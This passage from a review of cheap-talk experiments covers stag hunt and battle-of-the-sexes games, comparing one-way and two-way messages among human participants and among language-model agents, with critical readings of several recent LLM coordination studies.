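These follow-up sessions also show that speakers noticed the motive to mislead. With Game II's payoffs, speakers hunted hare 13 times, each time after announcing stag. With Game I's payoffs, where a hare hunter gains nothing by lying, they hunted hare 23 times and had announced it 20 of those times. Barcelona's speakers therefore lied when, by Aumann's reasoning, they should, but few of them wanted to hunt hare.

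The experiments also differed in the number of speakers, the medium and the participants. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that handwriting may be more credible than text on a screen, and that students in different places may expect different things of one another, but reaches no firm conclusion. There is some independent evidence that the number of speakers matters. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling summarize a 2005 experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton in which 52 percent of pairs reached the efficient outcome with one speaker and 34 percent with two. Russell Cooper and colleagues, using the payoffs of Game I, had earlier found that pairs reached it more often with two speakers than with one.

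### Messages compared with past behavior

People can also judge a partner by what the partner did last time. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) compared this information with messages about intentions in three games. They ran 13 sessions of 20 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Pittsburgh. Everyone played ten rounds of each game and met each partner once per game. Each point gave a player a 1 percent chance of winning a dollar.

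Each session used one of three conditions throughout. In the first, players learned nothing about their partners. In the second, one randomly chosen player in each pair sent a message naming an intended action. In the third, one player in each pair learned what the other had done against someone else in the previous round. Messages and observations began in the second round of each game.

| | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect | Cooperate against a defector | Cooperation, no information | Cooperation, messages | Cooperation, past action |
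|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 70 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| **Stag hunt** | 70 | 55 | 55 | 10 | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| **Chicken** | 70 | 80 | 40 | 50 | 54% | 56% | 63% |

In the stag hunt, cooperating means hunting stag. In chicken, each player wants to defect while the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. Without randomizing, chicken has two equilibria. Exactly one player defects in each, and each player prefers the equilibrium in which they are the one defecting.

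Duffy and Feltovich expected messages to be a better guide than past actions where the payoffs make messages credible, and a worse one elsewhere. In their stag hunt, hunting hare always yields 55, so a player who plans to hunt hare has no reason to lie. Speakers who announced stag hunted it 92 percent of the time, and their listeners hunted stag 98 percent of the time. The choices imply that both players hunted stag in 36 percent of pairings without either kind of information, 59 percent when one player saw a past action, and 76 percent with messages.

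Messages matched the speaker's next action 89 percent of the time in the stag hunt, while past actions matched it 80 percent of the time. Past actions were more accurate than messages in the other two games, by 72 percent to 63 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and 67 percent to 54 percent in chicken. Duffy and Feltovich had predicted this ranking. It is less clear that the more accurate signal led to better results, because receiving messages and observing past actions did not differ significantly in their effects on cooperation or earnings in any of the games.

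Past actions are informative largely because people tend to repeat them. In the stag hunt sessions without information, players who had hunted stag in one round hunted stag in the next 81 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for players who had hunted hare. Nobody was watching them, so they were not trying to build a reputation.

The prisoner's dilemma results fit the credibility tests less well. A promise to cooperate fails both tests there, but speakers in Pittsburgh kept about half of their promises, while those in Barcelona kept a tenth. Listeners in Pittsburgh cooperated 50 percent of the time after a promise to cooperate and 16 percent after an announcement of defection. One likely reason for the difference between the cities is that players in Barcelona had more to gain by lying. Defecting against a cooperator gained a player 10 points in Pittsburgh and 30 pesetas in Barcelona,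 and the gain in Barcelona was larger relative to the payoff from mutual cooperation. Farrell and Rabin's remark that people lie less than game theory suggests may hold mainly when lying gains them little.

### Finding out whether the partner kept a promise

A listener who distrusts a message and hunts hare may never learn whether the speaker was honest. If hare always pays the same amount, the listener can't tell from their earnings what the speaker did. People are often in this position outside the laboratory, since they see their own results and have to guess what others did.

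Charness and Grosskopf (2004), in *What makes cheap talk effective?*, had people play a two-player stag hunt in which the safe action pays a fixed amount. They varied whether players could send messages and whether players learned their partner's action. In the working paper, *Cheap Talk, Information, and Coordination*, players coordinated much more often with messages than without, even if they never learned their partner's action. When messages were allowed, learning the partner's action appeared to help further. Without messages, learning it led players to change their choices from round to round but did not overcome their pessimism about coordinating.

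Feedback may help by correcting unwarranted distrust. When people send messages and usually keep their word, a cautious listener who learns what the speaker did has a reason to trust the next speaker. A cautious player who gets the same feedback where nobody announces anything and most people hunt hare learns that caution was wise.

### When only one player gains from the better outcome

The stag hunts described so far reward both players equally for reaching the efficient outcome. In *Communication in stag hunt games*, Agranov (2024) tested whether talk still helps players reach that outcome when only one of them gains from it. The experiment recruited 136 participants online in the United States, with roughly 20 in each combination of game and message rule. They played 15 rounds with random partners and saw the results after each round.

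In both of Agranov's games, the efficient outcome pays the two players 18 in total. In the symmetric game, each gets 9. In the asymmetric game, one player gets 7 and the other gets 11. The player who gets 7 would also get 7 in the safe equilibrium and so takes a risk for no gain, which means only the other player strictly prefers the efficient outcome. The table gives the share of pairs that reached the efficient outcome in the last five rounds.

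| | No messages | One speaker | Two speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both players gain** | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| **Only one player gains** | 2% | 27% | 28% |

The main problem in the asymmetric game was that speakers often did not propose the efficient outcome. Disbelief mattered less, since with one speaker, both players did what the message indicated at least 80 percent of the time. Speakers proposed the efficient outcome in 92 percent of messages in the symmetric game. In the asymmetric game, they proposed it in 48 percent of messages when the speaker was the player who gained nothing from it, and in 38 percent when the speaker was the player who stood to gain. Agranov concludes that the inequality influenced players.

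The experiment tests an extreme case, since one player gains nothing. Agranov proposes a variant that pays 7.1 and 10.9, which would show whether a small gain for the disadvantaged player would restore the effect of talk. Participants could send only fixed statements of intent, and free conversation might have let them discuss the unequal split.

### Why people believe messages that prove nothing

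Ellingsen and Östling explain trust in messages that are not self-signaling by supposing that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. The simplest player in their model chooses at random and announces the choice truthfully. A one-step player assumes that the partner is this simplest type, and so believes the partner's message when listening. When speaking, a one-step player expects the partner to hunt stag half the time, so in Aumann's game this player hunts hare and, having nothing to gain from a lie, says so. A two-step speaker expects a one-step listener to believe the announcement, and therefore says "stag" and hunts stag. More sophisticated speakers thus keep their word because they expect to be believed, even though the simple, honest player their listeners imagine may not exist.

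The model accounts for the high rate of efficient play in Barcelona, but it implies that a lone speaker in such a game never lies, and most of the Barcelona speakers who hunted hare lied. *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?* (Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström, 2018) reports that people used one-way messages both to coordinate and to deceive in eight different games, and that the behavior of sophisticated senders is especially hard to reconcile with existing models.

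Players in that experiment faced each game once, whereas most of the other studies repeat one game within a small population. If early speakers in a repeated game happen to keep their word, listeners learn to trust, and speakers then have more reason to be honest. A few early disappointments can start the opposite process. Ellingsen and Östling note that results vary widely between sessions for this reason. The 18.5 percent figure for Game II comes from 200 pairings but only two sessions, although the two gave similar results. Messages still significantly affected beliefs and behavior in the one-shot games, so their influence does not depend on a group building trust over many rounds.

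The evidence is most consistent for stag hunts in which one player speaks and both gain equally from the efficient outcome. In *Communication in Games*, Agranov surveys these experiments and finds that one-way messages are highly effective, while results for two-way messages vary more. Farrell and Rabin expected talk to do a good deal to bring about the stag hunt. Their expectation has therefore held up well when a single speaker talks before acting, even if the message is not self-signaling.

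The studies differ most in how often players kept their agreements when both sent messages. In Manchester's Game II, both players announced stag in 65 percent of pairings, and they kept a quarter of those agreements. In Agranov's symmetric game, both players announced the efficient action in 62 percent of pairings. They chose that action only after two such messages, so they must have kept about four-fifths of their agreements.

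## One speaker, two speakers or turns

Both players take a risk when they hunt stag, so both need reassurance. If only one speaks, the listener hears what the speaker intends, but the speaker gets no reply and has to trust that the message worked. If both speak, each hears the other's intention, so two messages might work better than one. Experiments with people have produced conflicting results on this.

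Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, found a large advantage for two speakers. According to Ellingsen and Östling, pairs in that study's stag hunt reached the efficient outcome 0 percent of the time without messages, 53 percent with one speaker, and 91 percent when both players sent messages simultaneously. Burton, Loomes and Sefton found that one speaker worked better than two, and Agranov found the same in the game where both players gain.

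The payoffs may explain part of the disagreement. The 1992 stag hunt used the same payoffs as Manchester's Game I, which give a hare hunter no motive to mislead. Because two-way messages worked much less well in Game II, Ellingsen and Östling suspect that how well two speakers did in 1992 depended on the payoffs.

A second message can also do harm, because it may contradict the first. Agranov's players chose the efficient action only when both messages proposed it, so either player could block the efficient outcome by announcing the safe action. They also proposed the efficient outcome less often than lone speakers, who did so in 92 percent of their messages. When both players spoke, both messages proposed it in 62 percent of pairings, which means that at most 81 percent of their messages did.

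Burton and colleagues collected complete plans from some of their participants. By far the most common plan was to announce stag, hunt stag if the partner announced it too, and otherwise hunt hare. Two people with this plan will hunt stag together, but either would hunt hare after hearing a single announcement of "hare."

### When players disagree about the best outcome

Lo's couple have a different problem. They want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers a club. Economists call this game the battle of the sexes. Suppose each gets 3 for meeting at their own favorite place, 1 for meeting at the other's favorite, and 0 if they go to different places.

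| | Second player: opera | Second player: club |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: opera** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player: club** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Meeting at the opera and meeting at the club are both equilibria, but the players rank them differently. They need to decide who will give way, and their positions don't determine this, so reassurance is not enough. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied the same problem for firms considering entering a market with room for only one.

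Farrell assumes that players in identical positions behave alike. Without messages, each player insists on their own favorite place with probability *r* and otherwise gives way by going to the other's favorite. A player who insists gets 3 if the partner gives way, so insisting is worth 3(1 − *r*) on average. A player who gives way gets 1 if the partner insists, so giving way is worth *r* on average. Players are willing to choose at random only if these amounts are equal, so *r* must be 3/4. The couple meet when exactly one of them insists, which happens with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 37.5 percent. Each gets 0.75 on average, less than the 1 a player gets from meeting at the other's favorite place.

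Both players can also announce a place at the same time. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes Farrell's assumption that players treat the first pair of announcements that names an equilibrium as the literal truth and ignore all others. If they announce the same place, they go there. Otherwise, they play at random as before, which is worth 0.75 to each.

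Let *s* be the probability that a player announces their own favorite. The two possible announcements then have these average payoffs:

- **Own favorite:** 3(1 − *s*) + 0.75*s*
- **The other's favorite:** *s* + 0.75(1 − *s*)

These are equal when *s* is 0.9. The announcements agree when exactly one player offers to give way, which has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. In the other 82 percent of cases, the players choose at random and meet 37.5 percent of the time, which adds 30.75 percentage points. In total, they meet 48.75 percent of the time. The improvement is small because a failed announcement reduces the players' expected payoffs less than a failed meeting does. They can still meet after their announcements clash, so they insist more often when announcing than when acting.

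A second round of announcements hardly helps. When a second round will follow, each player announces their own favorite in the first round almost 99 percent of the time, and the overall chance of meeting rises only to 49.98 percent. More rounds cannot raise it above 50 percent. A player can get 1 by giving way immediately, so if further talk were worth more than 1, nobody would give way and the talk would achieve nothing. If the two payoffs from meeting are *a* and *b*, with *a* the larger, the same reasoning limits the chance of meeting to 2*b*/(*a* + *b*). This limit approaches 100 percent as the payoffs become more similar, but Farrell shows that the players still sometimes fail to coordinate if there is any conflict between them.

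Having a single speaker avoids the clash. As in Lo's analysis, the speaker announces their own favorite place, and the listener, who has no reason to doubt the announcement, goes there too.

| Who speaks | How often they meet | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 37.5% | 0.75 each |
| Both at once, one round | 48.75% | 0.975 each |
| Both at once, two rounds | 49.98% | Just under 1 each |
| One trusted speaker | 100% | 3 for the speaker, 1 for the listener |

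The listener gets less than the speaker, but still more than either player gets from simultaneous announcements. If a coin toss decides who speaks, each player's expected payoff before the toss is 2.

### One speaker and two in the laboratory

In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues had people play this kind of game under four conditions: no messages, one speaker, one round of simultaneous messages, and three rounds of simultaneous messages. According to Crawford, pairs matched 95 percent of the time with one speaker, almost always on the speaker's favorite outcome. With two speakers, they matched 55 percent of the time after one round and 63 percent after three. Crawford puts the rate without messages at 41 percent, while Ellingsen and Östling put it at 48 percent.

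Crawford considers these results very close to what Farrell's analysis implies. Lone speakers took advantage of their position, and only 2 percent of them announced that they would give way. When both players were allowed to speak, 27 percent stayed silent. This may have prevented some clashes, since a silent player doesn't contradict the other's announcement.

The speaker need not be one of the players. Crawford also describes an experiment by van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, in which players could not talk but received a public, non-binding suggestion about which equilibrium to play. When three efficient equilibria were equally good and treated the players equally, suggesting one of them raised coordination from 40 to 98 percent. A public announcement can thus settle which of several equally good outcomes players choose. But players followed suggestions of inefficient equilibria only 17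 to 25 percent of the time, and suggestions of an unfair equilibrium 16 percent of the time.

### Reasoning a fixed number of steps ahead

Farrell's calculation assumes that players find an equilibrium of the game with messages. Ellingsen and Östling doubt that people who are new to a game can do this. They use a level-k model, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. The simplest player is at level 0, and players at each higher level assume their partner is one level below them. Players who don't care which message they send tell the truth if they can predict their own action.

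This is how the first three levels play Aumann's stag hunt:

| Level | Lone speaker | Listener | When both speak at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Chooses at random and announces the choice truthfully | Chooses at random | Chooses at random and announces the choice truthfully |
| **1** | Says "hare" and hunts hare | Does what the speaker announced | Announces at random, then does what the partner announced |
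| **2** | Says "stag" and hunts stag | Does what the speaker announced | Says "stag" and hunts stag, whatever the partner announced |

When both players speak, a level-1 speaker now also hears from the partner before acting. Since level-0 players announce their choices truthfully, the level-1 player plans to copy whatever the partner announces. But the player has to speak before knowing what that will be, so can't predict their own action and therefore sends a random message.

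Level-2 players expect to be believed under either rule, so they say "stag" and hunt stag. Players at higher levels do the same.

Suppose a fraction *p* of the players are at level 1 and the rest are at higher levels. With one speaker, both players hunt hare if the speaker is at level 1 and stag otherwise, so they reach the efficient outcome with probability 1 − *p* and earn 9 − 2*p* each on average.

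With two speakers, one player above level 1 is enough for the efficient outcome, because a level-1 partner will copy the announcement of "stag." The players can miss that outcome only when both are level 1, which happens with probability *p*². Each then sends a random message and plays what the other announced, so if one says "stag" and the other says "hare," their actions still don't match. All four outcomes are equally likely, with an average payoff of 6, so the population average is 9 − 3*p*².

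Players therefore earn more with two speakers than with one as long as fewer than two-thirds of them are at level 1. If half are at level 1, a second speaker raises the chance of the efficient outcome from 50 percent to about 81 percent. But the average payoff rises only from 8 to 8.25, because players fail to match one time in eight with two speakers and never with one.

Two-way talk hurts coordination more when the efficient outcome is also the risk-dominant one. Level-1 players would then choose the efficient action without any messages, and a lone level-1 speaker would announce it. If both speak, two level-1 players send random messages, each follows the other's message, and they mismatch half the time. The two-player stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which researchers have given to language models, has this structure. In the level-k model, letting both players speak could therefore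 create a coordination problem that the payoffs alone would not.

In the battle of the sexes, players at level 1 or above always coordinate when only one of them speaks. When both speak, two level-2 players each expect the other to give way, so both insist on their own preferred outcome and fail to coordinate. Two level-3 players also fail, because each expects the other to insist and so gives way. Crawford's *Let's talk it over* (2017) applies level-k reasoning to Farrell's analysis and finds partial support for Farrell's assumptions about how players use language. Ellingsen and Östling report that in Crawford's earlier work on level-k players, longer two-way conversations improved coordination, as they do in Farrell's model, but by different amounts.

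The level-k results depend on the slight preference for honesty, without which messages have no effect in the model. The model also predicts that players above level 1 will hunt stag whatever the partner says, but most of Burton and colleagues' participants planned to hunt hare if the partner announced it. Ellingsen and Östling find a better fit with a variant in which players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. A player who thinks the partner may be a truthful level-0 player has good reason to take an announcement of "hare" seriously.

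The same approach shows why everyone may need to speak in a weakest-link game. If all the players announce an effort level, a level-1 player matches the lowest announcement. A level-2 player can then announce the highest effort without risk, because they can lower their effort if anyone announces less. If one player stays silent, a level-1 player has no information about the silent player's effort, and matching the lowest announcement is no longer clearly the best response. A level-2 player then can't rely on the others to match it. Ellingsen and Östling quote a review by Camerer and Weber which finds that large groups of people reach efficiency only when all of them send messages and everyone knows all the messages.

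### When each player has private information

One reason to let everyone speak is that each person may know something the others don't. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues tested this on 144 University of York students in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (2025). Pairs played a battle of the sexes in which meeting at a player's own favorite always paid that player 1. Meeting at the other player's favorite paid 0.65 with probability 60 percent and 0.90 with probability 40 percent, and each player knew only their own value. Before acting, one player, both or neither reported a value, which could be false. Players had a new random partner in each of 20 rounds.

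The total payoff is highest if the player who loses less gives way. When both players report their values, the player who reported 0.90 can give way if the reports differ, and both can play at random if the reports are the same. With these payoffs, telling the truth and following this rule is an equilibrium. But truthful players still fail to match about half the time when they have the same value.

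With one speaker, the players can always match if the speaker gives way after reporting 0.90 and gets their favorite after reporting 0.65. If the report is truthful, this rule also produces the highest possible total payoff, whatever the listener's value. The player with 0.90 gives way whenever the two values differ, and if the values are the same, the total doesn't depend on who gives way. A second report would therefore add nothing useful and could create a tie.

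A lone speaker with a value of 0.90 gains 0.10 by reporting 0.65. Self-interested speakers would all do this, so the one-speaker game has no equilibrium in which truthful reports affect what the players do. In practice, speakers with a value of 0.90 told the truth 79 percent of the time, and listeners mostly acted on what they heard.

| | Truthful reports | Pairs that matched |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody speaks** | – | 52% |
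| **One speaker** | 81% | 69% |
| **Two speakers** | 78% | 63% |

When both players had the same value and reported it truthfully, they failed to match 48 percent of the time, close to the theoretical rate. But the overall advantage of one speaker over two was small. It was clearest for payoffs in the second half of the experiment, and the difference in matching was only marginally significant even in the last five rounds. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that a dislike of lying sustains the one-speaker result. They also think repetition may make people more willing to give way, since the same person does not always lose out.

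Players can also have private information about which game they are playing. *Coordination in games with incomplete information* (McDaniel, 2011) reports an experiment in which two players decided whether to enter a market. Only one of them knew whether the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and in some sessions that player could announce an intended action. Pairs played 16 rounds together and switched roles every four.

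McDaniel used two stag hunts. In the first, a player should take the risky action only if the partner is more than 2/3 likely to take it too, and in the second the threshold is 2/5. Talk benefited the informed player only in the second game, which is less risky. The message in that game would also have been self-signaling if both players had known they were in a stag hunt, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of lower risk from that of a more credible message.

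### Who speaks when language models play

The experiments with people described here used either one message or simultaneous messages. Software that connects language models can use other arrangements. In a simultaneous broadcast, every agent writes a message before any from that round are shared, and then every agent reads them all. If agents speak in turn, later speakers have read the earlier messages, while the first speaker knows only what happened in previous rounds. A developer can also limit message length, though one sentence is enough for a conditional offer such as "I will hunt stag if you do," which the fixed statements in most human experiments did not allow. Some designs restrict which agents receive which messages.

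Taking turns can resolve the battle of the sexes while letting both agents speak. Suppose two agents each speak once, with payoffs of 3 and 1, and follow Farrell's rule of acting on matching announcements and otherwise playing at random. An agent that hears "opera" before it speaks gets 1 by agreeing, but only 0.75 on average by answering "club." It should therefore agree, giving the first speaker its favorite outcome every time. This holds only if the conversation ends there. If the second agent could refuse and make the final proposal, it would do better to hold out for 3.

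Taking turns would also help the level-1 players in Ellingsen and Östling's model, who can swap plans when they speak at the same time. A level-1 player who speaks second believes the first announcement, plans to act on it, and says so. The first speaker believes this reply and acts on it, so the two always match, though not always on the better outcome. A later speaker still knows only what the others have announced, not what they will do, and knowing their announcements may also help it exploit them.

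*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) prompts each agent in a four-player stag hunt for a message and then, separately, for an action. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) uses two signaling games in which one agent writes a message and a second agent reads it along with its own instructions. It compares this with no communication, with direct transfer of the models' internal activations, and with a single model that has both agents' information. The second agent cannot reply in any of these conditions.

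Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues tested the battle of the sexes in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025). An agent gets 10 for matching on its favorite option, 7 for matching on the other agent's favorite, and 0 for failing to match. In sessions with communication, both agents wrote a message before acting in each round, and both could read the two messages. The experiment used GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which newer models have since overtaken. The agents played in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, for either one round or ten. The instructions described each agent as cooperative or selfish, and agents did not know their partner's description.

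This game has less conflict than the one with payoffs of 3 and 1, so simultaneous announcements should help more. Under Farrell's assumptions, they would raise the rate of matching from 48 to 71 percent. The models did not show this benefit. Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o went from almost never matching to matching moderately often. With messages, it improved only slightly and matched less often overall. Llama 4 Maverick improved modestly over the rounds when it had no messages and got slightly worse when it did.

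Results also varied by language. In Vietnamese, Llama 4 Maverick earned as much or more with messages in every condition. In English and Arabic, it often did slightly better without them, especially in one-round games. Buscemi and colleagues ran each configuration only ten times, and the wide margins of error make the smaller differences unreliable. The researchers suggest that messages may introduce noise or misalignment, but they do not establish the cause.

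In one-round games in English, the messages were easily long enough to propose an option or agree to one, averaging nearly 300 characters for GPT-4o and more than 400 for Llama 4 Maverick. But two agents can still fail to coordinate after a long exchange of messages if both insist or both give way. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), which compares natural language with numerical messages in several one-round games, likewise finds that the effect of messages depends on the model and that structured communication often impairs coordination.

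No published experiment appears to compare one-way with two-way messages between language models in the same coordination game. Such a comparison would help explain the results of Buscemi and colleagues. When both agents send messages and then fail to match, they may have ignored the messages, or they may have read two incompatible proposals and had no way to choose between them. If only one agent speaks, a listener that believes the proposal can expect 7 from going along with it and nothing from refusing. If the agents still failed to match, conflicting messages could not be the reason.

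## Whether a message channel moves language models to the better outcome

A message channel can help only if agents would otherwise miss the better outcome. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models coordinate in a single round without messages or history. In the two-player games, two copies of a model saw the payoffs, and each gave a probability for every action. The prompt asked each copy to maximize its own reward and told it that the other player was running the same model.

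The study scores the total payoff that the two answers imply on a scale from −1, the worst total the game allows, to 1, the best. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst symmetric equilibrium (one in which both players behave alike). In a stag hunt where the safe action pays a fixed amount, both hunting hare scores 0 and both hunting stag scores 1. The study tested thirteen models, with 12 to 30 trials of each game.

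The two strongest models did well without a channel. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the stag hunt, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible total in five of the seven kinds of game. The other 11 were smaller models whose weights anyone can download. Two of these, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt.

Playing against a copy makes the stag hunt easier. A hunter in Aumann's game normally has to be more than 7/8 sure that the partner will hunt stag. But an agent that expects its copy to reach the same conclusion only has to compare two outcomes: both hunt stag and get 9 each, or both hunt hare and get 7 each. This reasoning is usually called superrationality. Every agent in the study knew it was facing a copy, so the scores don't measure how these models would play against a stranger. Similarity hurts in games that reward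 choosing different actions, where several of the smaller models scored below −0.5.

Larger groups also did worse. Sinishaw and colleagues had the smaller models play games between two teams of two or three agents each, but left out the two strongest models because of the cost. The team game most like a stag hunt rewards both teams only if each has enough members choosing a target action. In this game, models scored between 0.06 and 0.59 with two actions to choose from, and between −0.02 and 0.24 with three. Messages can therefore improve outcomes more when there are more players, or when agents don't know whom they are facing.

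### One word in a four-player stag hunt

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* tested a message channel under those harder conditions. In its four-player stag hunt, each player gets 10 only if all four hunt stag, while a player who hunts hare always gets 3. The mixed groups had one copy each of Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, and played three rounds. With the channel open, each agent broadcast one word of its choice, read all four words, and then chose an action. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning before every answer.

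No agent in the mixed groups hunted stag without messages. With messages, the cooperation rate was 48.3 percent according to the published abstract of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, and 96.7 percent according to another version of the paper posted online.

The higher figure is probably right. The researchers also tested groups made up of two pairs of models, each pair from the same family. For these groups, one version gives 50 percent cooperation with messages and the other gives 100 percent. The version with the lower figure also reports that every agent in these groups earned exactly 30 points, which is possible only if all four hunt stag in all three rounds, for 10 points each per round. The true rate for these groups must therefore be 100 percent, twice the lower figure. Doubling 48.3 percent likewise gives 96.7 percent, allowing for rounding.

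A counting error would explain the factor of two. With the channel open, each agent gives two answers per round, a one-word message and a choice, and the prompts use a field named "action" for both. A program that divided the number of stag choices by the number of recorded "actions" would calculate half the true cooperation rate. Without messages, agents give only one answer per round, so the calculated rate would be correct.

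In the cooperative rounds, 73 percent of the messages were the word "stag." Some agents tried "together," "cooperate" or "hunt." The researchers found these words less effective and suggest this is because they don't name the action. The agents thus came to announce their intended action, for which experimenters usually give human players a fixed sentence.

The same-family groups did fairly well even without messages. They hunted stag 52.2 percent of the time and earned 17.9 points on average, compared with 9 for always hunting hare, though the results varied a great deal. The published prompt identifies players only by number, so an agent in its first round would get the same text in either kind of group. The difference between the two kinds of group may come from which models took part rather than from related models being able to predict one another.

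The two conditions also differed in their instructions. The message prompt asked for a word that would "help you coordinate with others," while the prompt without messages asked the agent to analyze "the risk of coordination failure." Some of the improvement could therefore come from the wording. A further experiment could test this by having each agent choose a word that nobody else sees. If those agents also hunted stag, the request to coordinate would be enough on its own. The paper doesn't give the number of stag hunt trials, but El Mir and colleagues later studied the same kind of game with six model families and 720 trials.

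### More cooperation and lower earnings

The same researchers also tested a message channel in a public goods game, where promises to cooperate are harder to believe. Four agents each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each token contributed therefore adds 0.6 to the group's total but leaves its contributor 0.6 worse off, because only 0.4 comes back. After seeing the contributions, agents can punish one another, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from the target.

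Messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 percent, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. The researchers explain that agents who signaled an intention to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. Exploitation only moves tokens from contributors to free riders, so the fall in the average must have come from punishment.

The payoff formula gives a rough idea of how much punishment there was. If the contribution rate is the share of tokens contributed, an agent would have earned this much on average over ten rounds before punishment:

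- **Without messages:** 10 × (20 + 0.6 × 9.6) = 257.6
- **With messages:** 10 × (20 + 0.6 × 14.2) = 285.2

Punishment then reduced each agent's earnings by about 73 tokens without messages and about 158 with them. Agents who neither contributed nor punished would have ended with 200 each, more than the agents earned in either condition. Agents averaged 211.7 tokens in 30 other trials of the game without messages, so the baseline varies between sets of runs. Still, the drop to 127.5 with messages is about twice the gap between the two no-message averages.

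The researchers then raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 4. With four players, a contributor now gets back the whole token, so a player gains nothing by free riding. Messages raised the contribution rate from 55 to 100 percent and earnings from 457.9 to 480 tokens. When three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, played this version, the cooperation rate went from 0 to 100 percent.

The paper describes 480 tokens as the best outcome for the group. But if everyone contributed everything, its formula would give each agent 80 tokens per round, or 800 in total. Either these agents lost 320 tokens each to punishment, or "100 percent" doesn't mean that they contributed all their tokens. The paper cites the OpenAI models as confirmation of its main findings, but it reports results for them only from this public goods game, and those results are not evidence about the stag hunt.

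### Steadier play over ten rounds

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* compared play with and without messages in 19,200 pairs of agents. Each pair used one of four small models and played one of four games for ten rounds, without knowing when the game would end. In half the pairs, the agents simultaneously sent each other one short sentence before each round. Six versions of the prompt presented the game as a neutral interaction, business competition, environmental policy, friendship, teamwork or diplomacy.

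The study's main measure is switching, or how often an agent changes its action from one round to the next. Across all the games, messages reduced switching from 63.8 to 18.9 percent. The earlier *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Loré, 2026) found a similar steadying effect with several versions of the prompt, although its size depended on the model and the framing.

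Steady play can be inefficient. In this study's stag hunt, two agents that hunt hare in every round never switch and earn 1 each per round. A pair that alternates together between stag and hare switches at every opportunity but earns an average of 3 each per round. If messages moved agents from the second pattern to the first, the switching measure would show the largest possible improvement while payoffs fell by two-thirds.

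In the stag hunt, which 4,800 of the pairs played, messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents hunted stag, the efficient outcome, from 55.9 to 82.5 percent. Mismatches fell from about 30 to 13 percent of rounds, and the average payoff rose from 3.38 to 4.37 out of a possible 5. With messages, these pairs reached the efficient outcome about as often as Charness's participants in Barcelona, whose rate rose more because they rarely reached it without messages.

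Nearly all the improvement came from two of the four models.

| Model | Stag choices, no messages | Stag choices, with messages | Average payoff, no messages | Average payoff, with messages | Switching, no messages | Switching, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 47.9% | 92.4% | 2.61 | 4.57 | 93.3% | 10.1% |
| **Granite 3.3 8B** | 57.2% | 85.7% | 2.40 | 4.22 | 80.5% | 14.7% |
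| **Gemma 2 9B** | 90.9% | 92.3% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| **Falcon 3 7B** | 86.5% | 86.2% | 4.12 | 4.14 | 25.1% | 24.6% |

Gemma and Falcon hunted stag about nine times in ten without messages, so messages could do little to raise the rate. The high rate is unsurprising, because a player in this game needs only 1/3 confidence that the other will hunt stag to do the same. In the friendship and teamwork versions, messages even made Gemma switch more often.

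Qwen and Granite had plenty of room to improve, but doubt about the partner probably didn't hold them back. Without messages, 88 percent of Qwen agents and 66 percent of Granite agents in the stag hunt changed their action after every round. They did the same in a game called Harmony, where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so trust is irrelevant. The researchers note that a tendency to avoid repeating the last letter would produce this pattern, but they did not test that explanation.

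Comparing the four games also suggests that messages had a more general effect than building trust. A is the cooperative action in every game. Snowdrift is another name for chicken.

| Game | Best reply to a partner who plays A | Both play A, no messages | Both play A, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | B | 42.2% | 72.3% |
| **Snowdrift** | B | 48.3% | 75.3% |
| **Stag hunt** | A | 55.9% | 82.5% |
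| **Harmony** | A | 57.5% | 83.4% |

The increase is 26 to 30 percentage points in all four games. If messages worked by making intentions believable, they should have helped most in the stag hunt, where agents need reassurance, and hardly at all in Harmony, where they don't. Repetition complicates the comparison, because cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma can be worthwhile when the game has no known end, but it doesn't explain the increase in Harmony. Much of the improvement in the stag hunt is therefore probably a general shift toward A. Since A was always the cooperative option and always listed first, part of that shift could be a preference for the label. The cheap-talk study did not rotate the labels to rule this out, as Sinishaw and colleagues did.

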